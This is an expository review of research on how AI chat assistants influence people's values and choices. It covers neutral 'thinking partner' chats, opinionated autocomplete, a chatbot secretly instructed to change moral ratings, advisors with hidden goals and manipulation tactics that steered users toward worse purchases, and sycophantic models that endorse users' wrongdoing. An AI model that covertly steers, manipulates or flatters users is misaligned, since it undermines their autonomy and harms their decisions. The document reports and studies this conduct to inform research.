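One study, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), made this kind of comparison for a whole conversation. Some people talked with a chat assistant, others only read an AI-written text, and everyone then answered questions about their values. The assistants were instructed not to recommend anything, much like non-directive counselors. Right afterwards, people who had talked with them put more weight on personal success than people who had only read, but the difference was gone by the next task.

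### Advice for three strangers

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 American adults online and gave each of them three dilemmas, adapted from posts by people who had asked for advice on Reddit:

- Someone can take a better-paid, more senior job in another city, or stay in a city that they and their partner like.
- An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation.
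- A 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away, but he pays half of his family's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

In each dilemma, the person's own plans conflict with what other people want or need. Participants wrote at least 30 words of advice about each one and then answered questions about their own values. They worked on the first and third dilemmas without AI.

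For the second dilemma, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of 50. Three groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers instructed each model to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them", and the instructions named no values. Every chat opened with the same prewritten message asking what was worth weighing, so that nobody began by revealing a leaning the model could agree with. Participants then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

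The fourth group, the control, read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. The text was merged from the three models' summaries of the dilemma and restated only considerations already in the post. Participants could not reply to it.

### How the questionnaire scores personal focus

The researchers used the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Like the questionnaire in Yun and colleagues' month-long chat study, it has 57 statements about 19 values. Each statement describes an imaginary person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). One example, from *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature."

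Schwartz sorts the values into four groups. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* lists the values in each, and Rahman and colleagues scored 17 of them:

| Group | Values | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | personal focus |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power over people, power through wealth | personal focus |
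| Conservation | personal security, security of society, obeying rules, not upsetting others, tradition | social focus |
| Self-transcendence | caring for people close to you, being dependable, concern for everyone's welfare, nature, tolerance | social focus |

The labels are rough. Someone who cares about their own safety scores higher on social focus, because personal security belongs to conservation.

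To avoid asking the same question twice, the researchers split the questionnaire into three sets of 19 statements, each with one statement per value. In a trial run with 100 other people, each set gave similar results to the full questionnaire, but average scores for some groups of values differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, about the size of the effect the study later found. The researchers therefore varied the order of the sets within each group of participants and adjusted for order in their analysis.

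The main result is a single score. If O, E, C and T are a person's average ratings for the four groups in the order of the table, then

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

Each multiplier is the number of statements about that value, so the score is the average of seven personal ratings minus the average of ten social ones. Suppose a woman averages 4 for openness to change, 3 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her score is 25/7 − 45/10, or −0.93, which puts her on the social side. If she later rates all three self-enhancement statements one point higher and changes nothing else, her score rises by 0.43 to 28/7 − 45/10, or −0.50.

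### Subtracting the control group's change

People's answers might have shifted without any chat, because they had just thought hard about someone's dilemma or had seen similar questions before. To allow for this, the researchers calculated

(chat group's change from first to second questionnaire) − (control group's change from first to second questionnaire)

For example, if a chat group rises from −0.40 to 0.10 and the control group rises from −0.40 to −0.30, the changes are 0.50 and 0.10, so the estimate is the difference, 0.40. Both groups read dilemmas, wrote advice and answered the questionnaire, so the effects of those tasks should cancel out. The estimate still includes the effects of anything that only the chat groups experienced, even if it was unrelated to what the assistant wrote.

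All four groups started on the social side. After the second dilemma, the three chat groups had crossed to the personal side:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward personal focus compared with the control group, in scale points | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The same shift in standard deviations (d) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Median length of the first reply, in words | 151 | 191 | 87 |

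All three shifts were statistically significant. On average, the ChatGPT group moved as far as the woman in the example. The shifts did not clearly differ between models, though the study was too small to detect modest differences. People who received more words did not shift more.

These effects are not large, but they are similar in size to those of deliberate attempts to change people's values. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments of that kind in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*. Rahman and colleagues describe the effects in that review as small to medium, even though the experimenters had named, primed or challenged particular values.

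After the third dilemma, the chat groups' scores differed from the control group's by less than 0.1 point, a difference that chance could explain. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third questionnaires while the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. Working through several such dilemmas may itself move people toward personal focus, in which case the chats mostly made that shift happen sooner.

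### Did people care less about others?

Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift. It rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points more in the chat groups than in the control group, which alone adds about 0.24 to the personal-focus score. Self-transcendence, which covers concern for others, seemed to fall, but largely because of how the researchers calculated the scores.

Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, so researchers usually *center* the ratings by subtracting each person's average rating from all of their scores. A centered score shows how much a value matters to someone compared with their other values, so it can fall even if their answers about that value stay the same.

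If the woman in the example rates the two unscored statements 4, her average across all 19 statements is 4.11 at first, so her centered score for self-transcendence is 5 − 4.11 = 0.89. When she raises her three self-enhancement ratings, her average rises to 4.26 and her centered score for self-transcendence drops to 0.74. Her concern for others seems to have weakened, although she rated the self-transcendence statements the same as before.

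Something similar happened in the study. People's average ratings rose after the chats, while their raw ratings for self-transcendence fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points. Rahman and colleagues point this out and say that participants did not report a comparable decline in concern for others. People said that success and power mattered more than before, so their other values ranked lower by comparison. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the assistants made people care less about others.

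Researchers disagree about whether to center. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that centering discards each person's average rating as a quirk of how they use the scale. They also show that it makes values fit more neatly into Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle with conflicting values on opposite sides. This matters because Rahman and colleagues compare the shift to a compass needle turning on that circle, away from self-transcendence and toward self-enhancement. The raw ratings give little support for the turn away from self-transcendence. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* runs every test on both raw and centered scores because of this disagreement. Centering doesn't change the personal-focus score, because it subtracts the same number from both averages and the subtractions cancel out.

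### Ratings, echoes and missing verdicts

Participants rated the assistant on seven measures, including trustworthiness, intelligence and the quality of its replies, but these ratings did not reliably predict whose values shifted. People who had only read the fixed text rated the assistant about as favorably as people who had talked with it. As with the pre-marked advance directives, people's satisfaction did not show whether they had been influenced.

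Their advice did reflect their own chats. The share of the advice's vocabulary that also appeared in the chat messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat than for someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. People rarely copied phrases, since the longest shared sequence averaged about one and a half words once common words were left out. Different people's advice did not become more alike. People seem to have picked up ideas from their own conversations, but this doesn't explain the change in values, because those who picked up more did not shift more.

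The researchers did not score which way people's advice went, so we don't know whether those who had talked with an assistant were more likely to tell the 23-year-old to move out. If they weren't, the shift affected how people described themselves but not what they recommended.

### Steering, or more time to think?

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on their own bias. Earlier studies have found that the values in models' output resemble those of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. A shared bias would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction, and it would mean that the models' agreement is not evidence of neutrality.

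But the experiment can't show that the models' bias caused the shift, because the chat groups differed from the control group in several ways. The chat groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma. They also had to put their thoughts into words, and the assistant could raise points missing from the post, which the fixed text could not. Perhaps anyone who spends longer on these dilemmas comes to sympathize more with the person who wants to take the job or leave home. If so, people were responding to their own reasons, and the assistant did not steer them. A group that spent the same few minutes writing notes alone, or talking with a person who had the same instructions, would help separate these explanations.

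The participants were also advising strangers. A man choosing his own cancer treatment has more at stake and has probably thought about it for weeks, which might make him harder to influence. But he might also talk for longer and reveal more about himself, which could increase the effect. The study didn't measure personal stakes, so its results don't show which is more likely. It also lasted a single session of about half an hour and relied on what people said about themselves. Someone who has just been discussing careers may rate ambition higher because it is on their mind, and still make the same decisions as before.

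### A neutral chatbot on defense spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tested a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. In a 2024 experiment, 336 Americans rated on a scale from 1 to 8 whether the United States should spend less or more on defense. They then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and rated the question again. One chatbot argued for lower spending, another argued for higher spending, and the third had instructions to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading anyone.

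| Chatbot | Average change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Argued for lower spending | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for higher spending | +0.18 |

People who used the neutral chatbot moved toward lower spending, and their average change did not differ significantly from that of people whose chatbot argued for lower spending. Rahman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a neutral model can change people's preferences.

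But this evidence is weak. The neutral group's shift was not significant after Wise and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They also report that 24 people in that group raised their rating and only 17 lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with an average drop. And the study had no comparison group that gave two ratings without a chat in between, so the drop might have happened anyway.

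The neutral group is more useful as a baseline for judging the other two. Wise and colleagues report a "backfire effect", in which people move away from a chatbot that argues against their values. They cite the 12 of 35 conservatives who raised their rating after talking with the lower-spending chatbot. But 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the neutral chatbot also raised theirs, so most of the 12 might have done the same with the neutral chatbot.

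### Persuasion that lasted two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a longer-lasting change, but their chatbot was trying to persuade people. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They had a five-minute chat after each rating and then rated the act again. In four of the chats, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. It had instructions not to reveal this. In the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats.

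| | Before | Right after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. Five-minute chats about unrelated topics such as dogs did not change participants' views of nepotism. This does not contradict Rahman and colleagues, because a balanced chat about nepotism itself might still have an effect.

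It is also uncertain how much of the persuasion lasted. After an unusually high or low rating, a person's next one tends to be closer to the middle, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so the two effects are easy to confuse. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at acts that people had first rated above 5. Right after the chats, ratings had dropped only where the chatbot had argued for leniency, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, those ratings stayed about the same while ratings of the undiscussed acts fell, so the gap narrowed, much as the control group in Rahman's study caught up with the chat groups. Their reported tests do not show how much of the gap remained at the end.

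### Advice about real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured people's behavior rather than their self-reports. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before the final decision, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and a third group received no advice. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

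The advisors had no instructions to stay neutral. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of its chats, compared with 33% for the human advisors. It also wrote about eight times as much, and participants found it far more convincing and trustworthy. Favorable ratings were again a poor measure of influence, this time because participants rated ChatGPT highly even though it had no clear effect on their decisions.

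One reason may be that ChatGPT adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. In the chats, it suggested giving £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. So a model's answer to a direct question may poorly predict how it will influence someone in conversation.

The result does not rule out an effect. The figures imply that talking with ChatGPT could have changed the average donation by anything from a £10 cut to a £1 increase, compared with no advice (95% confidence interval). Relative to how much people's answers varied, that range includes a drop as large as the smallest of the three shifts Rahman and colleagues found. The ChatGPT group also gave the least, as we would expect if the chats had made people more focused on themselves. Maier and colleagues' own analysis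 found only weak evidence that ChatGPT's advice made no difference compared with no advice.

### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Chatbot's instructions | Compared with | What people were deciding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Help people think, never recommend | Reading a fixed AI text | What a stranger should do | Ratings of their own values |
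| Wise and colleagues | Stay neutral, or argue for one side | The other chatbots | National policy | Rating of that policy |
| Teng and colleagues | Secretly change the rating | A chat about something else | How immoral an act was | Rating of that act |
| Maier and colleagues | Discuss the donation, free to recommend | A human advisor, or no advice | How to split their own prize | Money donated |

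The most important difference is probably the outcome measured. Saying that achievement matters a little more to you than it did ten minutes ago has no consequences, but giving less to charity means that fewer people get help. A small shift in reported values could easily be too weak to change a donation, which also depends on habit, income and a sense of what is fair. This is a guess, because no study here measured values and a real choice in the same people.

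The participants who received advice in Maier's study also stated an amount before the conversation, and that amount strongly predicted their final decision. They may have wanted to stick to the figure they had named, and it gave ChatGPT something to agree with. Rahman and colleagues designed their opening message to prevent this. If stating a view first protects people, an assistant could easily ask for one, as Yun and colleagues suggested for other reasons. But asking could also make people cling to a first answer they should have revised.

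Teng's effect seemed to last two weeks while Rahman's faded within minutes, perhaps because the studies asked different follow-up questions. Teng's participants rated the same eight acts again, so they could remember their earlier verdicts or the arguments behind them. Rahman's participants had moved on to a new dilemma and answered new statements. An argument about nepotism is still relevant when someone is asked about nepotism again, but a general sense that ambition matters may fade once the topic changes.

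Even a brief shift in a person's values can matter if an assistant records them before the shift fades. Suppose the man with prostate cancer talks through his options with an assistant, which then asks what matters most to him and writes a summary for his doctor. The summary will record his values when the conversation has influenced them most, and the doctor may rely on it weeks later. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation or again after a delay. If the man's answers before the conversation and a few days after it match each other but differ from the summary, the doctor should probably trust those answers instead.

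## Assistants that lean: biased suggestions, hidden goals and agreement

The models in Rahman's experiment were told to stay neutral, so it is hard to tell what in the conversations influenced people. Other researchers have deliberately given assistants a bias and checked whether people shifted in the same direction. They tested writing suggestions that favor one side, advisors with a hidden goal, and chatbots that agree with whatever the user says.

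### Suggestions that finish the sentence

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how the text might continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key. The researchers gave GPT-3 a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for society when it assisted one group, and that it is bad when it assisted another. Its suggestions still tended to follow the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the assigned side.

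*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who had the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues call this effect "latent persuasion" and compare it to a default, because it makes one opinion easier to express than others. Unlike a patient, who can see the X on a pre-marked form, a writer cannot see which suggestions a different model would have made. A model may also favor one side without anyone intending it to.

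Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested whether people were simply learning new arguments from the suggestions. In the first of two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone, one got suggestions in favor of testing, and one read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved opinions nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and had a stronger effect than the list.

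Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who never accepted a suggestion. They weren't assigned to refuse, so they may differ from the rest. But they were probably not those most inclined to agree with the assistant, so the result is hard to dismiss.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. People who got biased suggestions shifted toward the assistant's position, while people who wrote alone did not.

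Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, according to the senior author, Mor Naaman, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

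Warnings have worked better in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people doing a medical task either how often an AI's recommendations were right or how often they were wrong, based on the same record. People who heard about the errors followed fewer incorrect recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

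The difference may be in what people can do with the warning. Someone who knows that an AI makes medical errors can check its next recommendation against the facts of the case, and someone who thinks a chatbot favors the other political party can discount what it writes. But a person told that the suggestions about standardized testing are biased still has to work out what he would have thought without them.

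Williams-Ceci suggests several explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written or infer their opinion from it, or the suggestions may simply keep one side's arguments in people's minds. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

All three explanations could apply to a patient who writes to his doctor with an assistant's help. Suppose the man with prostate cancer types "What worries me most is" and the assistant suggests "the cancer spreading". He does worry about that, so he accepts. The doctor then reads that this is his greatest worry, and the man may later believe he worked this out himself. Naaman avoids this problem in his own work by writing down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

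### Advisors with a hidden goal

The advisors in Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, could use a conversation to change people's minds, whereas a writing assistant only continues what a person has started to write. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the final version in September 2026. The 233 participants each considered three imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse purchases included a product that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The worse ways to handle a problem were avoiding it, venting and blaming oneself.

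Participants rated the options, talked with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. About a third had a neutral advisor whose goal was to benefit them. The others had an advisor with a hidden goal. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), this advisor's instructions gave it 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular worse option, 50 for another worse option and none for the best one. Some of these advisors also had a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

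The table combines results from the preprint with the published figures on helpfulness. The preprint gives two different figures for some purchases, so the table shows both.

| | Neutral advisor | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a worse option, purchases | 28% or 36% | 61% or 62% | 60% |
| Moved to a worse option, emotional problems | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Moved to the best option, purchases | 32% | 5% | 4% |
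| Moved to the best option, emotional problems | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Called the advisor helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the advisor helpful, emotional problems | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

According to Nonalgorithmic, the final paper reports that shifts toward worse options increased by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The figure for emotional problems is smaller than the preprint's, but the effect is still large for one conversation.

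The list of tactics did not reliably make the advisors more effective. A company that rewards an assistant for selling a product may therefore not need to teach it such tactics. Advisors that had the list relied mostly on pleasant methods. In the emotional scenarios, nearly half of their replies used what Sabour and colleagues call "pleasure induction", while about 5% tried to make people feel guilty.

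Some participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. For purchases, 13% of those whose advisor had a hidden goal did so, as did 29% of those whose advisor also had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8% and 10%, not clearly different from the 2.5% with a neutral advisor. More people might have voiced suspicion if asked directly, but asking can also create suspicion.

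The decisions were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by taking bad advice. Real buyers might look up a fitness tracker and find that it doesn't exist, but they might also be talking to an advisor they have trusted for months.

The researchers could see the harm only because they had built a best option into each decision. Most of us would say the neutral advisor gave good advice when it moved people toward that option. The choice between surveillance, radiation and surgery has no such option. An assistant could move men toward surgery with true statements about metastases, and an observer would see only that the men had changed their minds.

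### Why people may not argue back

People may give way partly because they argue less with a machine. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. When participants thought they were talking to a person, they wrote "but" and "however" more often, gave more reasons for their own view, and changed their minds less.

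Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but expect an AI's mind to be fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage. It also lost the advantage when people read a message they could not answer.

Arguing protects a person because it makes him think of reasons for what he already believes. This is useful if the advisor has a hidden goal, but less so if the person is mistaken about the facts. A man who wrongly believes that surveillance will shorten his life by years would do better to listen than to argue.

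### Chatbots that agree

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Unlike the other two leanings, it has no fixed direction, because the assistant leans whichever way the user already does.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what people asking for advice had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute and the community decided that they had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

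The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how agreement affects people. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other over eight turns.

| | Imagined dispute, one reply | Real conflict, live chat |
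|---|---|---|
| Felt more in the right after agreement than after criticism | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Were less willing to apologize or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

A friendly tone made no clear difference to these results, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person. Tomaino did find an advantage for the AI, but not when participants could only read a reply and not answer it, as in this test.

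People rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. The agreeing replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect, because people who hear only their own side have little reason to apologize.

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore compare only endorsement with criticism, and criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other party's account, so the criticized participants weren't necessarily judging themselves more accurately.

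Hall and Hart (2026) did include a chatbot without special instructions. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people each discussed their own relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot's results were close to the affirming one's for both enjoyment and depth of thinking.

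Assistants can learn to agree with users without developers planning it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people rate agreement highly, so training rewards it. This tendency also seems possible to reduce. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. But users may like a product less if the company adds such an instruction.

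### How a leaning becomes a stated value

An assistant's agreement matters when eliciting values because many people start with only a slight preference. Suppose the man with prostate cancer writes, "I suppose I'd rather just have it out." An agreeable assistant replies that this makes sense, since many men want the certainty that the cancer is gone, a reason he had not given. The assistant asks how the tumor has been affecting his sleep, he describes a bad night, and it replies with sympathy. When it then asks what matters most to him, he answers "certainty". Its summary for his doctor lists certainty as his main value and omits his "I suppose".

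The assistant wrote nothing false, and he agreed with every step. But if he had begun with "I suppose I could wait," it would have told him that many men want to protect their quality of life and asked about his work and his marriage, and the summary might have put avoiding side effects first. His opening remark decided the result, and it may have depended on whom he had spoken to that morning. The assistant helped create his preference for surgery, unless a fair questioner would have led him to the same choice, in which case it only made him surer.

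Nobody has tested this sequence with patients, but there is evidence for its main step. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme. The chatbots also increased people's sense of being better than average, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Political attitudes are usually older and firmer than a newly diagnosed man's view of radiation, so his view might harden more easily, but he also has more reason to think carefully.

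An assistant that agrees with people pushes each of them further in the direction they already lean. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average, so comparing averages, as Li and colleagues did to check whether their interviews influenced people, could miss the effect.

Knowing more about the user could make the problem worse. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation. An assistant that asks good questions about a user's values also collects the information it needs to tailor its agreement to that user.

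Assistants should not challenge everything. If Tomaino is right, a man who has to defend surgery will think of more reasons for it and end up more committed. Longer replies, like those in Hall and Hart's experiment, can come from someone reconsidering or from someone defending himself. The assistant could instead ask him what would make surveillance attractive, without arguing for it. This invites him to find reasons on the other side without having to defend his choice.

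### Leanings that nobody assigned

In the experiments on biased suggestions and hidden goals, the researchers chose which way the assistants leaned, but ordinary models also favor some values over others when people ask for everyday advice. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice for men and women. Each post described two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labeled each option with the main value behind it, such as fulfillment for moving and stability for staying. Chen's team then sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

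They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in each dilemma. For each pair of groups, they calculated how often a model picked one over the other when the two were in conflict. A group's overall "winning rate" is the average of its three results:

R(growth) = [R(growth over security) + R(growth over achievement) + R(growth over connection)] / 3

In a made-up example, a model picks growth over security in 60% of such dilemmas, over achievement in 50% and over connection in 70%. Growth's winning rate is the average of these, 0.60, and a rate above 0.5 means the model favors growth on average. In the study, all three models put growth ahead of connection in every forum.

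About 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. But a high winning rate doesn't prove bias. People who ask strangers whether to leave a town may have good reasons to leave, and a sensible friend might often tell them to go. The models also had to pick an option without explanation, while in a real conversation they could discuss both sides. Still, the result fits Rahman's suspicion that the models' shared leanings moved people toward personal success.

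Models can also favor whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, who gave six chatbots two versions of each of several policy dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma about wind turbines, a political staffer asks whether to make the turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In the other version, the pause is already policy, and when the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Across all the dilemmas, the chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new.

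This framing effect occurs in the advisor rather than the person asking. Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between chatbots, so asking a second one would seldom help. But the researchers found no clear sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating, and they did not test medical decisions. If the bias also occurs there, a man already under surveillance might hear more support for surveillance than a newly diagnosed man with the same test results and values.

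The two studies show leanings that seem opposed, one toward the status quo and the other toward growth, which often means change. However, the studies involved different models and different subjects, and "status quo" describes a situation while "growth" describes a value. A developer who corrects one leaning therefore can't assume that the others will shrink too.

### What developers' rules require

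Developers publish rules for how their assistants should treat users. The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025) with Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026).

| Leaning | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided suggestions | No steering through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints | No misleading through selective emphasis; balanced perspectives where relevant |
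| Hidden goals | The assistant must not pursue an agenda of its own | No hidden agendas; companies that use Claude may not have it manipulate users against their interests |
| Agreement | The assistant should give honest feedback instead of flattering users or always agreeing | No flattery or sycophancy, and no encouraging reliance that does not serve the person |
| Values in everyday advice | An objective point of view by default | Caution about promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people |

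Both documents deal with agreement directly. Hidden goals are more complicated, because the goal in Sabour's experiment came from whoever wrote the advisor's instructions. A rule against an assistant having its own agenda does not by itself cover this case, although the constitution's limit on what companies can ask for does. But the constitution also lets companies restrict the topics Claude discusses. A clinic that offers only surgery could have a legitimate reason to restrict its assistant to questions about surgery, and a patient would then hear about only one option. The constitution's safeguard is that Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can ask elsewhere.

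Built-in leanings are the hardest to write a rule about because nobody chose them and they show up only across thousands of replies. Advice to take the better job may be reasonable in a single conversation. A developer has to look for the pattern in tests like those of Chen and Wynes, and then decide on the right balance between growth and connection, which is itself a question of values.

Written rules also don't guarantee the behavior they describe. Genetic counselors had a rule against giving advice, but recordings of their consultations contained plenty of it. Similarly, the ordinary chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment behaved much like the one instructed to affirm people.

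The rules can also conflict. Both companies want their assistants to respect a person's right to reach his own conclusions, and both want them not to agree automatically. When the man writes that he would rather have the cancer out, an assistant that withholds its opinion follows the first rule. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as agreement, so he may think the assistant supports surgery. If the assistant objects, it may push him toward surveillance or make him more set on surgery.

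Honesty can also conflict with restraint. Suppose he asks the assistant which treatment it would choose. The constitution allows Claude to decline to give an opinion, but it also warns against vague answers that serve only to avoid controversy. An assistant can be both honest and restrained by saying that it won't recommend a treatment yet, and that his first message mentioned only the tumor. It can then ask about the side effects he hasn't discussed. The assistant is still choosing the topic, but he can see that and object.

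## Decision aids built on language models

Several research teams have built decision aids on language models, which can write something different for each person. Most of the medical systems end by proposing a treatment, while some agents for personal decisions only ask questions.

### An aid for juvenile arthritis

Juvenile idiopathic arthritis is a lasting inflammation of the joints that begins before age 16. Doctors can often choose among several drugs but have little firm evidence on which to try next. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid that asks patients about their treatment preferences in a questionnaire and adds their medical data. OpenAI's o3 model then proposes up to two drug plans, which the patient can discuss with the doctor. The researchers restricted the model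 to guidelines, drug information and studies that they had collected.

Three pediatric rheumatologists rated the aid's output for ten real cases:

| What they rated | Acceptable or excellent | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 97% | 93% |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 97% | 93% |
| Appropriate treatment | 70% | 60% |
| Factual consistency | 60% | 33% |

Before rating each case, the rheumatologists wrote down what they would recommend. The aid's combination of drug types matched each rheumatologist's in only one case out of ten, and it matched the treatment the patient had received in two. But the rheumatologists agreed with one another no more often. Two of the three pairs agreed in one case each, and the third pair never agreed.

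Low agreement therefore doesn't show that the aid was wrong, although some of its plans contained mistakes. In three cases it recommended methotrexate because the drug seemed to have worked before, but the earlier success had come from combining it with a second drug. The disagreement shows that the plan a family sees depends heavily on who proposes it. An aid that names two plans will usually leave out one that a competent doctor would have offered.

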